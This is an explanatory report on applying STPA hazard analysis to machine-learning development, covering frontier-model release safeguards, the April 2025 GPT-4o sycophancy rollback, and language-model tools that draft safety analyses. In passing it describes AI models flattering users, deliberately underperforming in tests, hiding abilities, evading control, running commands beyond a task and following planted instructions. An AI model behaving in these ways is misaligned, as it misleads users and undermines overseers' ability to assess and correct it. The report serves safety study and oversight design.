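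A brake computer can be a controller even though its only purposes are those of its designers. The same argument could be made for a layer, but it fits the training program better, because the training program has an objective, receives feedback on how well the model did on each batch, and changes the model's numbers accordingly. Each such change, called a gradient update, is then a control action rather than a controller. The guide words suit gradient updates well, since an update can be missing, as with the dead ReLU, or too large. The developers are the controllers above the training program because they set its learning rate and choose its examples. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* covers only this upper level, with data scientists as the controllers who modify the model.

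Step four of the handbook's method already covers faults inside a controller, such as a wrong process model. Leveson and Thomas even count the tuning values of an ordinary control program as part of its process model, and a network's learned parameters could be treated the same way. A fault in a layer would then be a cause of the braking agent's unsafe command, not a separate UCA.

Moving layers to step four would lose little, because a layer rarely has a context that an analyst can state. The braking agent can have a context such as "when a pedestrian is crossing". The third hidden layer of Chae and colleagues' network outputs 50 numbers, and nobody has established what any of them represents, so an analyst cannot say when one would be too high, and an engineer could not test a requirement based on it. The most usable entries from the innermost level of HILLS are about the learning rate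 and the number of layers. Developers choose both, so an analyst can list these choices as ordinary control actions of the development team.

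## Frontier models: decisions about release and safeguards

Someone has to decide who may use a trained model and what safeguards it needs. These decisions are hardest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because when people start using one, its developer may not know everything it can do.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a company that gives an AI coding agent to its own engineers. This internal deployment is usually a frontier model's first release, although the public never sees it. The company is generic, constructed from legislation and from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the findings describe a plausible company rather than any real one.

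### Safeguards that do not match the model

The analysis has six losses and eight hazards. The losses include leaked intellectual property and the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. The hazard most directly related to a release decision is H-4, in which the safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do or how independently it acts.

H-4 can occur without any safeguard breaking. Suppose the company upgrades its agent but keeps the monitoring software it tuned to the old agent. The monitors still work as before, but the new agent may behave in ways they were not designed to detect.

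Carlucci and colleagues derive two main constraints from H-4:

- SC-4a: the safeguards and oversight must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times.
- SC-4b: if the model exceeds them, the company must detect the mismatch, then either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what the current ones can cover.

SC-4a only restates the hazard as a prohibition, and nobody can test it directly, because a company knows what its tests have found, not what the model can "actually" do. SC-4b is more useful because it requires feedback about the mismatch and offers two remedies, and an engineer can check whether the company has a way to carry out each of them. SC-4c covers recovery after a loss. It requires the company to halt the model, audit what the model did and keep it halted until the company has validated the safeguards.

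The controllers in the control structure are a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the coding agent, with the company's codebase at the bottom. The engineer can stop the agent, instruct it by chat or change its permissions. The oversight team can stop the agent or replace its output with a more trusted model's output. The agent writes code and runs commands on the company's computers.

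### Twenty-two unsafe control actions

These seven control actions produced 22 UCAs. Carlucci and colleagues used the handbook's four columns.

| Guide word | UCAs | Linked to H-4 | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not providing | 7 | 5 | People do not stop, correct or override an agent that is misbehaving, or leave it with permissions it does not need; the agent does not do work that a valid task requires |
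| Providing | 7 | 7 | People interfere with an agent that is working normally; the agent writes harmful code or runs commands beyond its task |
| Too early, too late, out of order | 8 | 6 | People stop, correct or restrict the agent too late, or stop or correct it too early; the agent writes code before it has full instructions or after someone has cancelled the task |
| Stopped too soon, applied too long | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

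The links to H-4 are hard to follow. Stopping an agent that is working normally wastes its work but doesn't change how well the safeguards match the model. The analysis links H-4 to the oversight team stopping a dangerous agent too late, but not to the team never stopping it. It links neither case to H-6, the hazard that the agent acts faster than the company can detect and intervene, although a late stop is an obvious example.

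The table also leaves out the decisions that would cause H-4. An engineer can restrict the agent's permissions, but nobody in the control structure upgrades a monitor, sets an alarm threshold or approves a new model. The UCAs therefore cover how people respond to a mismatch but not how the company created it.

Amounts are also missing, although H-4 compares the strength of the safeguards with that of the model. For example, an analyst might write under "too low" that the company monitors fewer than TBD% of sessions when the agent works for hours without a human check.

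The most useful of the 22 is UCA-4.3a, in which the oversight team stops the agent after it has already produced harmful output. Carlucci and colleagues trace it to several loss scenarios:

- The team recognises the danger, but the company's approval procedure takes too long.
- The warning waits in a queue or gets lost on its way to the team.
- The warning arrives among so many routine ones that nobody notices it.
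- Automated systems have already picked up the harmful code by the time the command arrives.

In the generic company in the analysis, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. If an agent works for eight hours and does something harmful in the first minute, the reviewer sees it about eight and a half hours later. The agent has finished by then, so a faster stop command would not help. A better constraint, also in the analysis, is to slow the agent down or hold back its output until the reviewers catch up.

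### Who can restrict a release

Carlucci and colleagues found more about release decisions with a related method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which applies the same ideas about control to a written plan to find missing controllers and feedback. They used the published safety frameworks as the plan.

The plan gives an executive-level safety officer the authority to approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. It also mentions an ability to pause, restrict or reroute a model's use, but does not identify who has it. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that the published record shows who can expand a deployment but not who can reduce it.

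Carlucci and colleagues' own table of control relationships weakens this conclusion. In another row, the same officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment as part of decisions about scaling. The gap may therefore be narrower than they suggest and concern only who can quickly withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, but that does not settle who would give the order. As Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, a company may have assigned the job internally without saying so publicly.

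An analyst needs this information because each UCA must name its controller. These examples illustrate what the four guide words could add if the control structure included the release decision:

| Guide word | Illustrative unsafe control action [H-4] |
|---|---|
| Not providing | The safety officer does not restrict the model when it can do things that the monitors do not cover |
| Providing | The safety officer approves early internal use when the monitors fit only the previous model |
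| Wrong timing | The monitoring team retunes the monitors after engineers have begun to use the new model |
| Too high | The safety officer allows more than TBD hours of unsupervised work when the tests covered only short tasks |

### Why a developer misjudges its own model

None of these examples explains why a competent safety officer would approve the wrong model. For this, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, offer a list of causes that analysts can use as prompts in step four. They concentrate on systems already in operation, but several of their causes can affect a release:

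- The developer underestimates the model, because new abilities have emerged or because the model deliberately did badly in tests.
- The developer overestimates the model and gives it work that it cannot do.
- Training rewarded something other than what the developer intended, and the tests cannot tell the two apart.
- The safety constraints are missing, vague or out of date.
- People recognise that they should withdraw or restrict the model but depend on it too much to do so.
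- The organisation relaxes its safeguards too early because nothing has gone wrong.

Underestimating the model leads directly to H-4, since the developer then builds safeguards for a weaker system. More testing may help if an ability is new, but less so if the model is hiding it.

Better feedback would not change the decisions of people whose budget or reputation depends on a model, because they already know what they should do. A company could instead give the authority to withdraw the model to somebody who does not depend on it in these ways.

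Relaxing safeguards too early is a fault of duration, so an analyst who uses the changed guide words should list "relax the safeguard" as a separate control action. The absence of accidents is weak evidence that a safeguard is unnecessary. Suppose a company would have a serious accident in one year out of ten without a certain safeguard. If it dropped the safeguard, it would still have a 73% chance of going three years without a serious accident.

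Barrett and colleagues include "Deploy AI System" as a control action in three entries. All three concern a model that evades control or acts on its own decisions, not an evaluation the developer left out. Barrett and colleagues call their list preliminary and did not compare it with other frameworks. An ordinary product update shows how much damage a missing evaluation can do, even when the model is not deceptive.

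### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what happened.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blames the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, adds that the update introduced an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

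OpenAI's launch process for the update included automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on testing by experts and a trial with a small number of users. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of the testers' doubts, but launched it.

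The table below is an illustration made in hindsight. Neither account mentions STPA, and an analyst who knows the outcome will choose the right hazard. The hazard here is that the released model flatters users or agrees with them when it should not. Some entries describe what OpenAI did, and others describe faults that it avoided or that might occur in another release.

| Decision | Not providing | Providing | Wrong timing | Too low or too high |
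|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the reward signals | OpenAI includes no signal that discourages flattery when another signal rewards it | OpenAI rewards thumbs-up ratings when users tend to prefer agreement | OpenAI adds the ratings before it has a test for flattery | Too high: signals that favour agreement have more than TBD% of the total weight when users tend to prefer agreement |
| Evaluate the update | OpenAI runs no test for flattery when the update rewards users' approval | OpenAI uses a trial based on approval as its test of behaviour when approval was also a reward | OpenAI tests for flattery only after the release | Too low: the trial lasts less than TBD weeks when the harm builds up slowly |
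| Respond to testers' doubts | OpenAI does not investigate the doubts when no evaluation covers them | OpenAI approves the launch when testers report an unexplained change in behaviour | OpenAI approves the launch before anyone has investigated | Too low: the doubts carry too little weight when the evaluations have a known gap. Too high: any doubt blocks a launch when testers merely dislike a new style |
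| Roll back the update | OpenAI keeps the update when it is flattering users | OpenAI restores the old version when that version has a more serious fault | OpenAI starts the rollback more than TBD hours after the first clear signs | Too low: OpenAI restores the old version for only some users when the fault affects everyone |

#### The reward signals

Invented numbers can illustrate OpenAI's explanation that several changes together tipped the balance toward flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. With 15% of the weight on ratings, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.645. If two other changes each move another 15% of the weight to signals that give the same scores as the ratings, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.735 to 0.71.

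Each change would look harmless in a separate test, because the balance tips only when the signals' total weight reaches 40%. A limit on each signal would miss the problem, so the "too high" entry has to apply to the total. OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, as it does with every such update, but the test did not measure flattery and so could not show that the balance had tipped.

#### A trial with the same bias as the training

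The most instructive entry is under "providing" for the evaluations. The trial with users measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. If users tend to approve of flattery, training on their approval makes the model more flattering, and the model then does better in a trial based on their approval. A good result could show that users liked the update, but it was no evidence against flattery.

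Barrett and colleagues describe this cause, in which the tests cannot distinguish the intended goal from the one that training rewarded. Carlucci and colleagues also give a loss scenario for it, in which feedback is accurate but measures something that only correlates with the information the controller needs.

#### The rollback

According to OpenAI, the release was complete on Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Roughly five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback.

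The size of the release probably mattered more than the speed of the rollback, which does not look especially slow, since OpenAI needed the 24 hours to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, and the update reached everyone within two days. If OpenAI had limited it to 1% of users until Sunday, at most about 5 million people would have used it. "Release to more users" should therefore have its own row in the table, with a UCA for extending the update to more than TBD% of users when OpenAI has monitored it for less than TBD days.

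#### Which prompts OpenAI could have answered before release

OpenAI could have answered several of these prompts at the time, with what it already knew:

- **The missing test.** OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Research teams were already working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.
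- **The biased trial.** Anyone who compared the measures in the trial with the new reward signal could have seen the overlap without running an experiment.
- **The testers' doubts.** The testers had reported them before the launch.
- **The limits on release and rollback.** OpenAI could have decided in advance how quickly to extend an update and who could withdraw it.

An analyst could have answered other prompts only in part. They could have seen that giving users' ratings too much weight was dangerous, but not how much was too much. Finding that limit, or the right length for the trial, would have required experiments with the test for flattery that OpenAI lacked. Some causes were still unclear afterwards. OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

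The guide words probably would not have changed the decision to launch. OpenAI had already considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, so it did not need a prompt to consider this. It lacked a rule written before the launch, when there were no encouraging trial results to weigh against a vague feeling. Inverting the "providing" entry gives such a rule: OpenAI must not approve a launch when testers report an unexplained change in behaviour.

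OpenAI later adopted a similar rule, committing to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the trial with users looks good. The rule could block too many launches if testers object to every change of style, and some of the doubts about this update did concern its tone. Requiring an investigation before launch would be less disruptive than an automatic refusal, and would probably have been enough here, since the investigators would have needed a test for flattery.

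### What the companies' published documents name

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reported in 2025 that frontier companies did not describe in detail any structured approach to identifying and analysing hazards. The companies' more recent documents describe more of the process, mostly in terms of threat models, which are accounts of how a model could cause serious harm.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "structured processes" for identifying risks and developing scenarios and threat models. It cites two general standards for managing AI risk, ISO 42001 and the NIST framework, but does not name STPA or set out the steps of an equivalent method. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document on 28 May 2026, it said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

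Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that its assessments include "systematic risk identification". The risk management section of Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) describes threat modelling, internal lists of risk types and safety cases, but does not name STPA. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured way of thinking about a system's safety that should lead to a defensible argument. A safety case can include the results of an STPA, but its writer argues that a system is safe, while an STPA analyst looks for ways in which it is unsafe.

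Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is also organised around threat models. It supports its conclusions with numbered claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 8 July 2026, as the latest. The company's published summary of changes to the policy up to May 2026 does not mention STPA.

These omissions are not evidence of what the companies do internally. Google, for instance, uses STPA on its computing infrastructure, but the risk management section of its framework does not mention this.

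The frameworks do guard against some of the faults that the guide words reveal. Google sets alert thresholds meant to warn it before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, so that it doesn't assess the model too late. But it reassesses a later version only if the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. An update that only made a model more flattering would not meet this condition, although Google has other safety practices for risks outside the framework.

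OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also focuses on capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI updated it on 15 April, nine days before the company began to release the flattering version of GPT-4o. H-4 has the same limitation, because it compares a model's safeguards with its capabilities and autonomy. A company could satisfy both SC-4a and SC-4b and still release a model that is no more capable than the last one but treats its users worse. To find that fault, an analyst has to add, in step one, a hazard about the model's behaviour.

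## What practitioners find hard, and what language models change

Researchers did most of the published analyses of machine-learning development, choosing their own systems and working without a launch date. Product teams usually have a launch date and no safety engineer. Interviews suggest that their members would welcome STPA's structure but doubt that their companies would accommodate it. Language models can now fill in STPA's tables for a few dollars, but a person still has to judge the entries.

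### Thirty first impressions

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* is based on Shalaleh Rismani's interviews with 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All of them dealt with the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The aim was to learn how they managed these risks, what got in their way, and whether STPA or FMEA could help.

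Most interviews lasted about an hour. Rismani explained each method in roughly five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. She then discussed the method with the participant for ten minutes.

The participants agreed strongly that methods like these would give their work a useful structure. They liked that STPA starts from the people who could be harmed. Many also liked the four types of unsafe control action, which one called "the quadrant logic". Some said the types could be applied to design choices if the analysis came early enough.

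Participants found the control structure harder. Some did not know where to draw its boundary, or how to draw one for a model that has no single use. One research scientist had already found it very difficult "to get people to write down a model of the entire system". Many participants knew processes similar to FMEA, but parts of STPA were unfamiliar to them, and they wanted concrete evidence of what STPA delivers before trying it.

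The participants were reacting to a five-minute explanation and had too little time to comment properly on loss scenarios. Their jobs also made them a sympathetic audience. Two engineers are too few to represent the views of the people who would have to change the model.

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* also summarises a less optimistic earlier study, in which Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine-learning systems. They blamed weak incentives, the pace of the industry and a tendency to underestimate the effort a robust system takes.

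### Time, training and authority

Most of the obstacles Rismani's participants described would affect any careful method. Companies reward product teams for launching features, so a team that stops to analyse hazards may look slow. One research manager had a month to build a dataset for testing products against hostile use, and said this was always very difficult.

Frequent releases cause a more specific problem for STPA, because each change to the system can make part of the analysis out of date. The text-to-image study took 10 to 12 hours per scope. Repeating that work for every fortnightly release would take about an eighth of one person's time. Repeating only the rows that the release affects would be much quicker. A new model version, for instance, might affect three control actions, which means 12 prompts and an hour's work at five minutes each. But the team can do this only if it has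 kept the control structure up to date.

Training people to use STPA is also expensive. A product manager said that companies would need to "hire an entirely new type of person" and change their incentives dramatically for engineering teams to do this work themselves. Jatho and colleagues found that even researchers with an STPA expert beside them had trouble choosing a level of abstraction.

STPA is better suited to exposing unclear responsibility than any other obstacle. Another product manager did not know whether the research team or the product managers had to check that a test dataset was representative. Every UCA names a controller, so an analyst writing one about that check would see that responsibility for it was unclear.

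Some participants assessed risks but had no power to act on what they found. In the handbook's terms, they supply feedback but do not control anything. At some companies, the product team can choose whether to have an ethics review. If the team does not request one for a feature that could harm people who had no part in its design, an analyst could record this under "not providing".

An STPA table puts a name beside every decision that could cause harm, but it does not give the reviewers any authority, and it may meet resistance. A programme manager described teams that set their own standards of fairness without guidance and worry, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" People with that worry may prefer to leave the names out.

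### A hiking app with 1,159 hazards

Hong, Timperley and Kästner, in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried to reduce the time and training needed by having a language model, GPT-4o, do much of the writing. Their example is an app that recommends hiking trails. A user asks for, say, a trail that allows dogs, and the app searches an online database and replies in a chat. It had almost no safeguards beyond its written instructions and those built into ChatGPT.

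They also changed the order of the work. An ordinary STPA examines a system's existing controllers. Because the app had so few, they used the hazards to invent new controllers, then applied the guide words to those.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| People and organisations with a stake in the app | 20 |
| Losses | 145 |
| Hazards | 1,159, merged into 50 |
| Hazards for which they designed controllers | 3 |
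| Control actions used to illustrate UCAs | 1 |

The model analysed all 145 losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. It then helped merge similar hazards, while a person decided how broad each one should be. It also helped that person find 10 to 15 possible safeguards for each hazard, some impractical.

The control action in the last row is a change to the app's language model or its prompts, which data scientists make. The paper's entry for acting too early says that a premature upgrade, made without thorough analysis, can destabilise operations. This describes an outcome and has no usable context. A version that a team could act on would be:

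- UCA: the data scientists upgrade the language model when nobody has tested how the new version queries the trail database.
- Requirement: the data scientists must not upgrade the language model until somebody has tested how the new version queries the trail database.

The paper's loss scenario is better. In it, the data scientists trust the general improvements in a new version and do not check how that version works with the database.

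The most useful result concerns monitoring, where the first design had a dashboard but nothing to ensure that the operator looked at it or kept looking once notifications piled up. Hong and colleagues added automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false ones, and a person who checks in with the operator every month. Their checklist still covers duration, so it prompts an analyst to consider that the operator might stop looking.

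The choice of hazards is less convincing. The authors give one example of a hazard they would not have anticipated without the analysis, that the app recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. This is also the most serious hazard in their published sample, but they designed controllers for three others: poor personalisation, the lack of a central dashboard and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. The lack of a dashboard is not really a hazard, because a dashboard is one solution to a danger that the authors do not state.

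Hong and colleagues' position paper gives a worked example of the method but does not evaluate it. No developers outside the team tried it, and no safety expert checked the 50 hazards or looked for missing ones. The example shows that a language model can produce a long list of hazards with little effort. Hong and colleagues warn that developers without safety training may do a more superficial analysis with a model's help.

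### How good the entries are

Early users were unimpressed with ChatGPT. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of workshop slides, compares it with a motivated person learning the method. ChatGPT applied the handbook's criteria only after the user asked for them, and stopped applying them later in the same chat. When asked for a correction, it changed only as much as the request required, whereas a person who understood one correction would often improve the rest of the analysis too.

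*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects measurements from several studies. Diemert and Weber (2023) found useful information in 64% of a model's answers about hazards, and Charalampidou and colleagues (2024) found that experts had to correct about half of the UCAs that ChatGPT-4 wrote. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025) reports weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when they carried out STPA by themselves, although ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive.

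The lowest figures come from HAZOP, where *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports that between 19% and 37% of the models' scenarios were semantically valid. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, which is a serious bias because a procedure depends on somebody following it every time.

These percentages do not show a trend, because each study used its own task and its own standard for a good answer. Newer models have also surpassed the ones tested, so a team should test the model it intends to use.

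Safety analyses are hard to evaluate. Siddique argues that they have no definitive correct answers to check against, because the right severity rating depends on where people use the system, experts disagree for good reasons, and nobody can confirm before an accident that a list of hazards is complete. The last point matters most, because a test based on known hazards leaves out any that everyone missed.

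Researchers have still built benchmarks. Siddique cites Dokas's *From hallucinations to hazards* (2026) as finding that performance varies considerably between hazard categories, though Siddique's text and reference list credit different authors. If the finding is right, a good average score could hide a category in which the model is nearly useless. *SAFARI* (2026), an industrial benchmark for hazard analysis with language models, followed in September.

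### Guide words for the analysis tool

A tool that writes safety analyses can cause harm, for example by citing a standard that does not exist. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues therefore applied STPA to an STPA tool they built, in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026). The controllers in their analysis include the language model, the program that checks its output and the engineer on call.

Here are four of the faults they found, restated in the guide words used here. The tool itself uses the handbook's four types.

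| Guide word | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not providing | The tool does not log a call to the language model when an engineer needs to trace an entry to its source |
| Providing | The tool follows a system description when somebody has planted instructions in it |
| Wrong timing | The engineer sends out the report before anyone has resolved the errors that the checks found |
| Too high | The tool demands too much similarity between entries when two models describe the same hazard in different words |

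The last fault arises when the tool compares entries from several models. It divides the number of words two entries share by the number of distinct words across both, and counts a score above 0.4 as a match. "Doctor ignores sepsis alarm" and "physician disregards sepsis alert" share one of seven distinct words, so they score 0.14 and count as a disagreement. When Tetteh and colleagues compared the entries by meaning instead, the match rates were 43 to 61 percentage points higher.

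The tool's best feature is that an ordinary program, not the language model, creates the table. The program makes a cell for every combination of controller, control action and type of UCA. The model must then write a UCA in each cell or explain why none applies, so it cannot silently skip a guide word. But if the model leaves a control action out of the control structure, the program creates no cells for that action.

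Tetteh and colleagues tested five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and an automatic landing controller for drones. The average number of UCAs per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. Nobody established how many were correct, so the longer lists may contain more real hazards or more repetition.

Tetteh and colleagues also tested whether models could rediscover eight safety rules that the researchers had derived for running the tool, such as keeping a log and recording the model version. When the tool analysed itself, a stronger pair of models mentioned all eight and a weaker pair mentioned three. They conclude that the model's ability is the limit, but another of their results makes this doubtful. When they lengthened the description of the tool from 227 words to 490 without adding any components, coverage rose from three rules to eight, apparently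 with the same weaker pair. The test searches the output for keywords, and a longer description supplies more of them.

A further experiment used 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a citation. Adding 21 instructions on doing STPA raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The requests test much the same behaviour the 21 instructions prescribe, so the gain mainly shows that the models follow specific instructions. No practising safety engineer scored the answers or the analyses, and the authors call such scoring the most important validation still missing.

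### From listing to judging

If an engineer spends five minutes on each of the 183 UCAs, reading them takes more than 15 hours, which is longer than the text-to-image study's lead author needed to analyse a whole scope by hand. The shorter list of 45 takes under four hours. The analysis can therefore take longer with a tool, even if the tool does all the writing.

The engineer could read faster, but judging takes most of the knowledge. Any current model can write that a bank's fraud team might retrain "before enough fraud reports have arrived". Judging that statement requires somebody at the bank who knows that customers take 60 days to report 95% of the frauds, and whether the team can wait that long. A reviewer without that knowledge can confirm only that the statement sounds reasonable.

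Automatic checks can encourage a language model to invent numbers. Tetteh and colleagues' tool flags vague words such as "timely" and requires a measurable condition in every constraint. Its instructions give the example of a warning within 200 milliseconds. A model can pass the check by supplying a number that nobody has measured, and the number will look like an experimental result. Writing "TBD" for an unmeasured value, as the handbook does, is safer.

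Missing entries are harder to catch than wrong ones, which a reviewer can find by reading the page. If half of 100 entries need correcting, experts can do that in a day or two, but reading those 100 entries more carefully will not reveal a hazard that the model omitted.

### What a draft does to its reader

Siddique argues that a draft by a language model makes such omissions harder to notice, and calls this effect the "competence shadow". It has four causes:

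- The draft's categories influence what the analyst thinks of as a hazard.
- The analyst spends most of the time checking what is there, which leaves little for finding what is missing.
- An analyst who thinks of a hazard that the model did not mention is more likely to doubt it and drop it.
- Managers see how quickly the draft appeared and shorten the schedule.

Siddique then estimates how much damage these could do. Assume that an analyst working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the model finds 65%. If the analyst reviewed the model's draft with undiminished ability, they would together find about 95%. But suppose that the first three causes reduce the analyst's ability to find new hazards to 80%, 30% and 70% of its former level, and that a shorter schedule reduces it to 60%. The share they find is then:

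0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) × 0.85 = 0.68

The analyst improves the model's result by only three percentage points, leaving it 17 points below what the analyst would have achieved alone. Siddique compares this arrangement with three others.

| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| The model drafts and an analyst reviews | 68% |
| The analyst does the analysis and the model only formats and cross-references it | 84% |
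| Three analysts and the model work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| The analyst finishes a first version, then the model looks for gaps | 90% |

Nobody has measured these percentages. Siddique acknowledges choosing the inputs to illustrate the argument, and the paper's theorems prove only what follows from those inputs. Some of the arithmetic is also wrong. Siddique writes that reviewing a draft does no harm if the model finds at least 74% of the hazards, but the paper's formula gives 84%, almost as many as the analyst finds.

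The comparison also favours the last two rows. The third row is based on three analysts, and with one analyst the same formula gives 84%. The 90% in the fourth row assumes the analyst has as much time as before. Siddique acknowledges that a shorter schedule would affect this arrangement too, but leaves that effect out of the formula. If managers cut the time as severely as in the first row, the result falls to about 67%, no better than reviewing a draft.

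On these assumptions, protecting the analysts' time matters as much as having them work first. The evidence that AI can make skilled people perform worse comes from outside safety engineering. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. A similar experiment with hazard analysis would be fairly easy to run. Safety engineers would all analyze the same system, half of them after seeing an AI draft, and the researchers would count the hazards each group adds.

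Until somebody does so, the cautious approach is for a team to pick its five most important control actions and apply the guide words to them by hand before letting a model fill in the rest and look for gaps. At five minutes for each guide word applied to each action, the manual step takes less than two hours.

### A template that arrives filled in

A team that finds all this too demanding can use an FMEA. Torc's version, developed for autonomous vehicles, divides machine-learning development into 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing how the deployed model performs. The template already lists ways each step can go wrong, with possible causes and a recommended practice for each. The team adds scores, actions and an owner.

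The template has guide words of its own, including "missing", "incorrect" and "too little". Several of its entries would fit in an STPA table:

| Step | Fault in the template | Nearest guide word here |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data requests | Late requests lead to training on outdated data, for example from another season | Wrong timing |
| Preprocess data | The team does too little to turn raw data into useful features | Too low |
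| Analyse the model | The team relies on a single measure of performance | Providing |
| Deploy the model | The team has no way to return to an earlier version | Not providing |

With such a template, a busy team doesn't have to draw a control structure or start from an empty table, and the scores can help it decide what to fix first. Safety assessors in the car industry already know the format. Torc points out that ISO TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, recommends an FMEA of the training process, so the completed template also helps with certification.

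The recommended practices do not always match the faults. For inadequate features, the template recommends documenting every transformation of the data, which helps engineers trace a mistake but does not create the missing feature. For delays in importing data, it recommends checks on data quality. A team using the template as a checklist could complete both rows and still have both problems. A filled-in template may also narrow its readers' thinking, as Siddique fears a language model might, because both supply the categories in advance.

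The original 11 steps begin after somebody has decided what the model is for. A team using them to build the prescription risk score would have had no row for questioning whether drug diversion was the right target. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap with a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analysing hazards at the whole-system level. It also adds a step for constructing labels or rewards, and it adds scoring criteria written for machine learning because the traditional criteria had proved ambiguous. It illustrates these additions with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot. A team could use STPA for Step Zero and the template for the rest.

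### STPA at Google

Google has shown that a large software company can use STPA. Its site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, use the method to find design flaws before they cause an outage. According to USENIX, they have adopted all of Leveson's accident model, including a companion method for investigating past incidents. Google calls STPA a "paper and pencil method" and reports increasing success in finding problems early enough to fix them.

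Google has also had to adapt STPA, and its engineers discuss changes that make the method more practical for commercial software in the podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. They still treat the analysis as work for people, who have to decide what the system is for and which losses matter. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) teach STPA with a case from the engineers' own work in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*. Participants read a guide to handling outages, identify the controllers, control actions and feedback in it, and draw the control structure.

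These accounts are about running software, not developing machine-learning models. Google describes its subject as "pure software", and the workshop exercise concerns services that slow down, return errors or stop. The approach should carry over to the later stages of a machine-learning project, since releasing, monitoring and rolling back a model resemble the same tasks for other software. It is less likely to help with choosing data or labels. A fraud model trained on wrong labels answers every request promptly and without returning an error message, so a service that uses it can meet all its reliability targets while failing to detect fraud.
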